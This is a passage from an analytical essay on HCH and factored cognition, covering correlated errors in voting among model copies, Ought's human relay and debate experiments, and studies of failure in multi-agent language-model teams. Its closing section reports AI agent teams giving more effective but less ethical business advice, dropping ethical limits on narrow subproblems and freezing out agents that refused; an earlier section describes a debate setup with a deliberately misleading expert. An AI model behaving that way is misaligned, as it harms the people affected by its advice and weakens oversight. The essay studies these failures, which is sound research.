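| Independent slips | 30% | 96% | 100% |
| Half slips, half questions that fool every copy | 30% | 54% | 55% |
| Questions that fool every copy | 30% | 30% | 30% |

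Voting can even make errors more likely. If each copy has a 60 percent chance of being misled by a question, a single copy has a 40 percent chance of answering correctly, but a majority vote of 101 copies has only about a 2 percent chance.

Christiano draws a similar distinction in *universality and security amplification*. He imagines that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of his copies could cope with this, because it's very unlikely that more than one of them would feel the urge on the same day. Counting votes wouldn't help if a situation provoked the urge in all of them.

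The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how organizations should combine fallible judgments. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone who reviews it approves. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extend this theory to reviewers who share mistakes. In one of their examples, each reviewer approves 80 percent of good projects and 25 percent of bad ones. With three reviewers who judge independently, the rules compare as follows:

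| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 25% |
| All three must approve (hierarchy) | 51% | 2% |
| Two of three must approve | 90% | 16% |
| One approval is enough (polyarchy) | 99% | 58% |

A hierarchy is best when approving a bad project would be a disaster, and a polyarchy is best when rejecting a good one would do more harm. Hugh could use a strict rule for a plan to rebuild a bridge and a lenient one for deciding which ideas deserve another hour's thought. But if the three reviewers always agree, how he organizes them makes no difference, because every rule approves 80 percent of good projects and 25 percent of bad ones.

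In between, sharing some mistakes puts a floor under the error rate. Li and Hai suppose that each vote depends partly on something all the reviewers share and partly on something of their own. If each reviewer is right with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their underlying judgments, then an infinitely large majority is still wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)/√*ρ*)

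where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For copies who are right 99 percent of the time, a correlation of 0.6 leaves an error rate of 0.13 percent however many vote. If errors on different questions are independent, that gives the 121-node tree an 85 percent chance of success, which may be acceptable. The tree with 29,524 nodes would have practically no chance.

Correlation doesn't always create a floor on the error rate. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a majority vote with enough voters still finds the truth when something they share makes them less reliable, as long as it never makes most of them wrong. So the number of questions that mislead most of Hugh's copies matters more than how similar the copies are in general.

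### How often language models fail together

Nobody can measure this for copies of a person. The closest test is to ask one language model the same question repeatedly. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which accepted or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. When they asked one model several times with some randomness, the median correlation between its judgments was 1.00, and a majority of three such votes was hardly better than a single vote. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude predicted how particular people would vote and gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99 percent of them.

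A person might vary more than this, since what he thinks of in an hour depends partly on chance. However, Meyerson and colleagues found almost no repeated errors in a first test of 10,000 moves. The tasks probably explain the difference. A model that can move a disk correctly makes only occasional slips, but one that has learned a common misconception will repeat it whenever someone asks.

Different models also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models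 that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models got 84 percent of the questions right, less than the best single model's 91 percent.

A useful way to express this is the effective number of votes. If *N* voters make errors with an average correlation of *r*, their combined vote is about as steady as that of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

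independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. Adding any number of similar models could never raise this above 2.6. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94 percent of the time, but the panel managed 72 percent, practically the same as its best member. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, although Kohli expected fewer than one such question if they had judged independently.

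Agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed. When the nine models were unanimous, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. Agreement among copies of Hugh should be even weaker evidence, since the copies differ less from one another than models from seven families do.

People seem to be more independent of one another. Human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on Kohli's measure, depending on the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, while typical figures for groups of people are between 0.1 and 0.3. An office automatically gets some of this independence by hiring different people, but HCH loses it by copying one person.

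### Varying the method

Hugh could tell one copy to work forward from the crash records, another to assume that the junction plan has failed and look for the reason, and a third to start from what other cities did. Tests of language models suggest that changing the instructions alone achieves little. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), four models answered questions about legal documents. Voting over three identical prompts changed their accuracy by −0.40 to +0.41 percentage points. Voting over three different prompts changed it by +0.19 to +1.11 points, but a further sample didn't confirm the benefit. Kohli's panel also had only about two effective votes, whichever of three prompts it received.

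Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested mixed prompts on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Eight attempts with the same prompt solved 39.3 problems on average. Mixing in prompts such as "work backwards" or "try small cases first" gave scores of 40, 40 and 38. One reason for the lack of clear improvement was that the alternative prompts were worse on their own, so they added weaker votes along with any variety.

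Nitarach also argues that varied prompts had no positive correlation to reduce, because the errors of repeated attempts were already negatively correlated. The calculation doesn't support this. For any problem that some of the *N* attempts solved and others didn't, the paper's formula always gives a correlation of −1/(*N* − 1), whatever the pattern of mistakes. The calculation also leaves out the problems on which every attempt failed, where shared mistakes would show up. The scores are still evidence against relying on varied prompts, but they don't show that a model's repeated errors are independent.

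Using different models helps somewhat more. Li and Hai found correlations of about 0.6 between models from different families, well below the figure for one model asked repeatedly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds large differences among four pairs of models answering difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer in 2 to 47 percent of cases, depending on the pair. So a designer who can choose the models may be able to find some that complement each other. Li and Hai had no clear evidence that avoiding models from the same family was enough, and they recommend measuring which mistakes the models share.

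HCH can't use this remedy without giving up the idea that every node is Hugh, although Collman's suggestion that "Hugh" could be a whole team would add some variety. The copies can at least use different evidence. Three copies who read the same records may all report the same wrong number, but if one estimates deaths from police records and another from hospital records, a gap in the police records will affect only one estimate. If the figures differ, Hugh knows something is wrong, though both copies may still forget to ask about pedestrians.

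Hugh can also check the answers instead of only counting them. On 98 percent of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of the fifteen models was right, but the majority often outvoted it. The best majority vote solved 42 of the olympiad problems, while 20 attempts by the same model would include a correct answer to about 45 or 46. A parent who can check the answers could pick the right one even when most copies got it wrong. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends examining the agents' reasoning instead of relying on how many reached each conclusion. For Hugh, this might mean finding the first step on which two copies disagree and asking a new copy about it. This won't help when all the copies follow the same mistaken reasoning.

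### A tree of 2<sup>100</sup> nodes

A tree with a hundred levels and two subquestions per node has about 2<sup>100</sup> copies. Shah expects training to approximate it fairly badly, but argues that a bureaucracy of that size could use strategies that no human organization can. Wentworth, who thinks bureaucracies get worse as they grow, replied that a much larger one might at some point start to behave quite differently. But he added that people could say that about anything, and that the difference might be for the worse.

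The voting calculations suggest that each of them is right about some problems. Suppose that all 1.27 × 10<sup>30</sup> answers in such a tree have to be right, and that copies are right 99 percent of the time and make only independent slips. Requiring a lead of 16 votes on each question would add little work and, by Meyerson and colleagues' formula, give the whole tree about a 98 percent chance of success. But if one question in a hundred billion billion fools every copy, the tree will contain more than ten billion such questions, and it will fail because voting can't correct an error that every copy makes.

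Other strategies don't need every node to be right. The search for a safe's combination is a polyarchy, because one success is enough, and an enormous tree can succeed where no office could. But a larger search also finds more wrong answers that convince Hugh. If his copies were looking for a scientific theory and wrongly approved only one bad theory in a trillion, they would still approve a billion billion bad ones among 10<sup>30</sup> candidates.

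Shah offered HCH's size mainly as a reason not to trust intuitions about offices too much, and didn't claim that size alone would make HCH work. Shah thought size was a reason for optimism only if a small group of people with fifteen minutes each does at least slightly better than one such person, and larger groups do better than smaller ones.

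## Experiments in which people solved problems in small pieces

People can test Shah's condition for small groups. Ought (2018) came close to doing so that autumn with a game in which programmers took ten-minute turns working on mathematical puzzles.

### The relay

The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both a mathematical idea and a working program. An easy one asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a shared code editor. Every ten minutes a new player took over, until somebody found the answer, which the website could check. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes.

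Between September and November, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, spent about 48 hours on them and solved four. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people.

The low success rate, four out of forty, may partly reflect how little time each problem got. Ought counted 281 turns, or about seven per problem, so the average problem got 70 minutes of work, no more than one person working alone might have needed. Some chains went well. Three players in a row built on one another's work and solved a problem called Prize Strings, and on another problem the answer after 13 turns was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million.

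The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours in total on Pandigital Step Numbers, a problem about counting numbers that contain all ten digits and in which neighboring digits always differ by one. The players' program kept track of which digits each number had used, but one line failed to mark the first digit. The mistake was still there when the last player finished. Finding a bug like this usually requires understanding both the problem and the program, and by then each player's ten minutes weren't enough to understand either.

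Catching up on earlier work was the most common difficulty. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but had no clear next step. This player spent a few entire turns reading. But on a problem about prime numbers, the player read in the notes that the group needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The player could write this test in ten minutes without understanding the rest, much as a copy of Hugh could prove a lemma.

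The players found some remedies themselves. They put labels in square brackets and crossed out dead ends, so that newcomers could see what to read. On one problem with messy notes, several players used their turns to tidy up and write out the next steps. Ought also found it helpful when players restated the problem more simply, wrote tests for the finished parts, and spent part of their turn planning the next person's. Most people needed several attempts before they stopped trying to get as far as possible on their own.

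The organizer concluded that people dividing up work should decide what each part should produce before deciding how to do it. If Hugh had followed that rule in the traffic example, he might have noticed that he needed figures on deaths, not crashes.

### What people concluded from it

Wentworth heard about the relay from a participant who said that the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating work. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought anyone who had worked at a company would expect exactly this. This account may be true of many chains, but it doesn't fit Prize Strings, or a problem on which seven people steadily improved one another's mathematics.

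Shah had predicted the difficulty before anyone played. The programmer who proposed the game had suggested a problem about cubes that would probably take one person up to five hours. Shah expected a relay to take more than 50 times as long (250 hours, or 1,500 players) and thought it might never succeed unless one player could solve the problem alone in ten minutes. Shah was more hopeful about a 45-minute problem, but thought the fifth player might well work out the answer alone and ignore the first four.

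Shah therefore didn't regard the result as bad news for HCH, and said later that 30-minute turns would have been much more promising, even for somewhat harder problems. If catching up takes eight minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for useful work and a 30-minute turn leaves 22, so tripling the turn allows eleven times as much work. But a harder problem would also take longer to catch up on. Shah couldn't find an earlier record of this view about longer turns, and Ought didn't go on to test them.

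The organizers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person. They hadn't compared the two rigorously, and they couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software caused the poor results. Some players couldn't have solved these puzzles alone with any amount of time. The organizers' caution seems right for the success rate. The relay is better evidence of how such work fails, because a poor choice of puzzles wouldn't easily explain the ten-page document or the surviving bug.

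### Reading questions in ninety seconds

The relay arranged people in a chain. To arrange them in a tree, Ought built Mosaic, which its *Factored Cognition* describes as a prototype web app for dividing questions recursively, with pointers. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In most sessions, they answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Each person saw one small part of the work at a time and usually had 90 seconds for it.

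A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, about twelve times as long. The groups finished only a few questions, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so the researchers came to prefer a limit on how many characters each person could read and write.

Some of the trouble was administrative. The researchers had planned to have a person decide who worked on what, but this was harder than they expected, so they wrote software to do it. The participants also never agreed on some basic conventions, such as whether to give back remaining time they couldn't use well, though copies of Hugh would at least share a view on that.

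Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions probably hadn't reached the hardest part of it. A twelvefold slowdown does no harm in an ideal tree, where labor is free and every answer seems to arrive immediately. The slowdown would matter if it grew with the difficulty of the question, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it did from seven short sessions, nearly all on one kind of question.

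### Choosing between two experts

In March 2019 the researchers switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that producing an answer to any interesting question required an extremely large tree, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the review. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to make the judge accept a plausible wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question went to both experts, and a new judge then had to decide, in the same way, which of their two replies was honest. The experts were allowed to mislead, but not to invent quotations. Because one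 expert was arguing for a wrong answer, the setup was closer to max-HCH than to a tree of well-meaning Hughs.

By October more than 60 people were working a combined 150-plus hours a week, but Ought hadn't shown that judges could reliably pick the honest expert. One tree ran for more than two months without reaching an answer, even though 22 people worked on 42 subquestions in 195 assignments. To make trees finish, the researchers introduced a version in which the two experts agreed to explore only one path down the tree and accepted each other's answers everywhere else.

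The researchers had hoped that players who wanted to win would discover good strategies for asking questions. The players found some tricks, but many worked only for album reviews or under the rules of this game. A more general idea, from Christiano and a researcher at Ought, was for judges always to ask the experts for a procedure for choosing between the answers, and then follow it. Ought thought none of the strategies was sufficient on its own, and decided that a few people would have to work on them intensively.

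Dozens of people with months of practice didn't produce the safeguards as a by-product of playing, which supports Wentworth's view that somebody has to work them out beforehand. Collman, who expected a hand-picked team to find them, could reply that the researchers had only just decided to try that.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) reports a simpler experiment. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using short quotations. In the longer version, the argument also used subclaims, each with its own quotations. A second expert chose quotations as evidence against the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true, without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. The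 group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

The researchers collected 2,722 judgments. These are the results with the passing mark that worked best for each kind of argument:

| | Claim alone | Claim with quotations | Claim with subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Correct decisions | 55% | 65% | 69% |

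People who never saw the review could therefore catch most of the false claims, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. The researchers chose the passing marks after seeing the data, which makes the results look better. Under another reasonable rule, where a step passes if about three quarters of its judges think it more likely true than false, the longer arguments led to correct decisions only 59 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for rejecting every claim.

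The difference between the last two columns is too small to show that an extra level helped. Judges at the top of the longer arguments also had somewhat more text to read, and Ought's staff had written the claims to suit arguments of that length.

The judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they thought most steps were probably valid, even when the argument's conclusion was false. For the longer arguments, the best rule almost let the most skeptical judge reject a step alone. Copies of Hugh would presumably disagree less, so the choice of rule would matter less, but they would also lack the unusually skeptical judge this rule depended on.

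Under the three-quarters rule, the judges wrongly accepted nine claims, and in eight of them failed to notice that some evidence was missing. One claim was that the critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the critic discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but the critic was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because objections had to be quotations, and the review contained no sentence stating what the argument had left out.

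Another claim said that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were older, since one had graduated from college, but the clues were scattered through perhaps 5,000 characters and an objection could use only 200. Ought describes the general pattern with a claim *S*, a quotation *q* and the full text *t*:

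*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

The judges can reason correctly from *q* and still be wrong. A similar problem led them to reject some true claims. A critic might spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and a few short quotations can't convey the same impression. Weak or indirect evidence of this kind contributed to six of the twelve wrong rejections.

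Ought proposed letting people state objections in their own words, which would probably have exposed the gap in the argument about China. It also expected larger trees to help with indirect evidence, but had not shown that they would. Evans (2020) announced the results to other alignment researchers in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Dai later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments, but got no reply there.

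By then the organization had moved on to software that helps people make forecasts and read research. Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, regards this as a continuation of the human experiments, with language models doing the small pieces. During those experiments, Stuhlmüller said that their purpose so far was to improve the setup, not to measure whether factored cognition works. This was a sensible way to begin, but the series ended before the researchers had a setup they trusted, so Dai's description seems fair.

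### Strangers, beginners and chains

Several of the relay's problems would be smaller for copies of Hugh. The players were mostly strangers of very uneven ability who couldn't be sure that the code they inherited was sound. Copies would have the same ability and write notes and programs in the same style, but they would still have to catch up on earlier work. The player who had opened the ten-page document compared the experience to a person returning to their own project after a break, when poor notes slow them down even though they wrote the notes themselves.

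The lack of training also makes HCH look worse than it might be, because designers could give Hugh a tested manual before copying him. Results from Turkomatic, a system that asks online workers to divide a task and then do the parts, suggest that this could help. According to a summary on 1Cademy, unsupervised workers had trouble planning, but workers succeeded at an interesting range of tasks when the researchers recruited more knowledgeable people and the person requesting the job could review and edit work in progress. HCH could have knowledgeable workers but not this supervision, because the Hugh at the root can't supervise a billion copies.

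A wrong manual can also do harm. In an experiment where people passed on limited information about how to use a tool, the next person could do worse after receiving a theory of why it worked. The researchers suspected that people with a theory stopped experimenting too soon.

Because the relay was a chain, each player had to deal with everything the earlier players had left behind, which made the task harder than that of a child in HCH, who starts with a single question. The chain also made the relay easier, because every player could read the original problem and so could ignore the notes and solve it alone. A copy deep inside weak HCH can't do that. Players also learned from the website whether their final answer was right, but nobody can tell the council whether its plan is right.

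The volunteers had no careers at stake and little reason to deceive one another, so the relay is a small test of Dai's argument about incentives. Although they were honest and wanted the same result, they still spent much of their time reading. They may also have wanted to make the progress themselves, since new players tended to push ahead when they should have been helping the next person.

HCH would have far more workers than any of these experiments, which is an advantage when a website can recognize the right answer. But its problems would be far larger compared with each worker's time. One person working alone would have needed two to nine turns to solve a problem from the relay, and about three to seven for one from the 90-second Mosaic sessions. The tree of 1.1 billion copies is for problems that might take one person thousands or millions of turns.

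## Coordination failures in teams of language-model agents

Nobody has organized people on the scale of HCH, but software developers now run small trees of AI agents every day. An agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as searching the web or running a program. In a typical team, a lead agent splits a request into parts and gives them to other agents, which often run on the same model. Each of these agents works in its own context, meaning the text that a model can take into account at one time, and sends back a report, which is the only part of its work that the lead agent sees.

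*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a system very close to weak HCH. When the model reaches a subproblem, it opens a new context containing only that subproblem. It can open further contexts from there, and each context returns only its answer to the one that opened it.

These teams are the closest working systems to HCH, but their members are trained models rather than human copies. If developers trained the models partly on people's ratings, they may have some of the habits one would expect from max-HCH. Many of them can run tests or share files, which brings them closer to strong HCH. Unlike in HCH, labor isn't free, because everything the models read and write costs money. Most of the teams that researchers have studied also have only two or three levels and at most a dozen agents, so they provide little evidence about a tree with ten levels.

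### A catalog of failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, drew up a catalog that many later studies use. They started with 150 traces, which are complete records of what the agents in a team wrote and did. Expert annotators helped to sort the failures into 14 kinds and agreed closely on the labels (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks for building teams, and the failures in it divide as follows:

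| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent repeats a step that is already finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent misjudges what another one knows or is trying to do |
| Verification | 23.5% | An agent approves a result after a superficial check |

The copy who counted crashes misjudged what his parent was trying to do. A parent who can't read the records falls back on superficial checks. Some of the teams had an agent whose only job was to check the result, but it might check only whether a program compiled.

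Part of the largest category doesn't apply to HCH. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that repeated steps and lost conversation histories come from agents sharing one process, and don't arise when each agent holds its own context. The study adds some failures that require agents working for different people, which HCH should avoid because it has a single asker at the top. It also adds failures that require only private information, which every copy in HCH has.

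Other failures come from weak models. In *MASLab* (2025), a team running on a fairly small model failed many questions on two tests of knowledge and mathematics. In more than half of these failures it never produced an answer, because an agent had broken a formatting rule. Hugh would be unlikely to fail for that reason.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair some teams without changing the model. One redesign raised success by 9.4 percent and another by 15.6 percent, but neither solved the problem. Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the shares in the table may differ today.

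A newer catalog attributes many failures to whoever is in charge. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers agents that debate, often under a moderator or supervisor, and counts 1,702 traces with a coordination failure. In 1,379 of them, the moderator or hierarchy chose badly, left a conflict unresolved, or made an error worse. In 348, the supervisor asked weak follow-up questions or didn't direct the agents toward unresolved problems. In 219, the team gave a wrong final answer although its members had pointed to a better one. Parents in HCH do the same job as these supervisors but have less chance to watch the work.

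These catalogs are only as reliable as their failure labels. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs often finish without any error message, just as the junction plan reached the root with no incorrect figures. Even when given the correct answers, several language models assigned different failure types to the same outputs. All three categories are probably common, but their exact order may be wrong.

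### When a team beats one agent

Single agents fail too, so a list of team failures doesn't tell a developer whether to use a team. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, agents worked separately and their answers were simply put together at the end. Centralized teams had a lead agent that divided the work and checked it. In decentralized teams, agents debated with one another. Hybrid teams had a lead agent but also let the others exchange some messages.

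Kim and colleagues ran 260 combinations of model, structure and task, with the same total budget for thinking in each structure. The last two columns give the change in success relative to a single agent, so +81% means that the team succeeded 1.81 times as often:

| Task | Single agent's success | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | +9% |
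| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

On average the teams did 0.3 percent worse than one agent, but the results varied widely by task. Analyzing a company's finances is easy to divide because one agent can read the news about regulation, another can read the official filings, and a third can work out the effect on operations, and none of them needs the others' details.

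In Minecraft, each step changes what the player can do next. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stones in place and made the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between the agents used up the budget. Simon's account would predict that dividing the task this way works badly, since the links between the steps are much stronger than the links within them.

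Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that a team will probably do worse than a single agent if that agent already succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The rule fitted 15 of 16 further combinations of model and task. They call it their most robust finding, but the evidence that teams help less as the single agent improves became much weaker once they allowed for having only six sets of tasks. The result that held up was that models which do well alone also do well in teams.

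Kim and colleagues estimated from the traces that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, and centralized teams amplified them 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. They can't refer to the number of failed tasks, because a single agent already failed more than half the time. Measured by finished tasks, Kim and colleagues put the increase at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Independent agents succeeded 37 percent of the time, centralized teams 46 percent, and single agents 47 percent.

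A lead agent did help keep information from getting lost. Agents sometimes ignored an established fact that they needed for the next step. The rate of this error was between 16 and 25 percent for single agents, but 8 percent for centralized teams. Hybrid teams had more misunderstandings and conflicts over who should do what (12.4 percent) than centralized ones (1.8 percent). Direct messages between siblings are one of the main attractions of strong HCH, but here they caused some confusion.

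The fixed budget makes these results too pessimistic for HCH. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and Kim and colleagues calculated that beyond three or four agents, each had too little of the budget left for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in teams building web applications, where each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. Neither limit would apply to an ideal HCH tree, where labor is unlimited.

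### Spending more

Anthropic's research product uses a team of agents without such a limit. A lead agent plans the research and starts several others, which search in parallel. According to Anthropic's June 2025 post *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the team did 90.2 percent better than a single agent on the company's own test. One task was to find the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team could divide the companies among its agents, while a single agent searched slowly for one after another and failed.

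The team also used far more tokens. Willison (2025) quotes the post's figures, which show that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team uses about 15 times as many. Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. This is good news for HCH because it suggests that much of the team's advantage comes from doing more work, and that dividing the task serves mainly to fit that work into several contexts.

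The early versions wasted much of this effort. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025), a summary of the post, describes instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", which led several agents to do the same searches. Longer task descriptions fixed this, which is encouraging because the parent only had to add a few sentences. But a developer could diagnose the problem from the duplicated searches, while the copy who counted crashes left no such sign of trouble.

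Larger and more recent experiments support the same conclusion. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes tests in which many agents looked for flaws in software, built a game together and traded in simulated markets. According to one set of online notes, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, 45 agents shared a forum and found tasks with many parallel parts far easier than tasks that needed coordination. Agents also readily started their own helpers, according to the notes, but didn't treat other agents as peers with goals. This matters less in HCH's tree of questions than it would in an office, because a parent in HCH only needs helpers.

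### Copies that read by pointer

The most favorable evidence for the structure of HCH comes from *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), which aimed to have a model answer questions about texts far longer than it could read. The root model receives only the text's length, a short piece of its beginning, and a name that refers to the whole text (a pointer, in HCH's terms). It then writes a small program that cuts the text into pieces and sends questions about them to copies of itself or to a smaller model.

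Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the subquestions. They varied how many levels the tree could have below the root. With no levels, the root could still write programs to search the text, but had to do all the reading itself. Scores are out of 100:

| Task | GPT-5 reading the text directly | Pointer only | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
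| Questions about a large program | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| Classifying and counting entries in a list | 44 | 36 | 56 | 57 | 58 |
| Comparing every pair of entries | 0.1 | 44 | 58 | 66 | 76 |

For the first two tasks, nearly all the improvement came from the pointer. GPT-5 scored zero on the research questions when it had to read the documents directly, because they didn't fit in its context. Once it could search them, it hardly needed helpers. An ordinary programming agent scored slightly higher still (94) when given the documents in a file.

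Helpers made a larger difference when almost every entry mattered. In the hardest task, the model had to consider nearly all pairs of entries, and its score kept rising with each added level of helpers. The same programming agent scored just 5 on this task. There were only 20 questions, so the difference between two levels and three may be partly luck. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, adding one level of helpers slightly raised the score on the counting task but lowered the score on the questions about programs from 66 to 56.

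Two features of the design seem to explain why so little got lost. A program can send out thousands of subquestions in a loop, so the root doesn't have to write each one, whereas Hugh would have to write them all by hand in fifteen minutes. The answers also go into the computer's memory, where the program can count or compare them exactly, so nobody has to condense ten reports into one.

Hugh could also do this if his copies had computers, and it would have helped add up the city's crash records. But the method works best when the root can describe in advance what to look for in each piece and how to combine the answers.

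### Two copies with half the facts each

An experiment by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, isolates the cost of dividing information between copies. They gave one copy of a model a complete problem. Then they gave two copies half of it each and let them exchange up to 50 messages. Neither half was enough to find the answer. The collaboration tax is the difference between the average scores:

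tax = (score of one copy with everything) − (score of two copies with half each)

Sun and colleagues base this on Marschak's theory of teams. Unlike the copies in the two-coin game, these two can tell each other everything they know, so nothing prevents them from doing as well as a single copy. The researchers chose 32 tasks that one copy could usually solve and ran each 50 times. They let the single copy revise its answer once, since the pair had several chances to reconsider.

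All eleven models lost performance, most of all on spatial tasks such as finding a path on a map, less on questions about relationships, and least on puzzles with a set of constraints. Positions on a map have several equally good descriptions, depending on which corner one counts from. Pairing two copies of one model evidently didn't prevent the losses, even though copies might be expected to count from the same corner. One wrong step also ruins the rest of a path, while a mistake about one relationship may affect only a single question.

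The researchers then looked for the point at which conversations failed, and found four common lapses:

- An agent stated something that neither half of the problem contained.
- Neither agent asked the other for a specific fact.
- The agents didn't put the facts from both halves together before deciding.
- The agent that received the answer accepted it without working it out again.

Failing to combine the facts was the best single predictor of the loss. Most failed conversations contained at least two of the lapses. The agents could usually do the reasoning, since a single copy given all the facts solved the same problems.

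Adding four sentences to the instructions, one for each lapse, recovered a substantial part of the loss. This supports Shah's argument for procedures worked out in advance. In weak HCH the parent would have to ask for both halves, write them side by side and redo the final step. The agents in this experiment also knew that a partner held the other half, whereas the copy who learned the detour's route did not know that another copy knew the school's address.

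When agents accept each other's answers without checking them, the whole chain can become too confident. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the team committed to a confident figure. This is an example of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption. In another case, the agents criticized one another's estimates, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often either failure happens.

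### When nobody has the job

Teams can also reach conclusions that their members would have rejected working alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams. Ten of the 12 tasks were consulting jobs modeled on real cases of corporate wrongdoing. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted to increase its profits, which a real lender had once done through discriminatory lending. A language model scored each proposal as business advice and against the ethical principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

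The teams gave more effective but less ethical advice than single agents did. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from single agents refusing the job, but it was still 2.27 points when the researchers excluded all refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found a gap.

Shen and colleagues trace it partly to lost purposes. An agent with a narrow subproblem, such as cutting a cost, reasoned about that subproblem and dropped the ethical limits on the whole project. The teams also lost their most cautious members, because when an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on with the willing agents.

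A parent in HCH might do the same without meaning to. If one child says that a question seems misguided and nine send useful answers, the parent will naturally build his own answer from the nine. Copies of Hugh would differ less in what they refuse, but they get different questions, and the child with the most worrying question may be the only one who objects.

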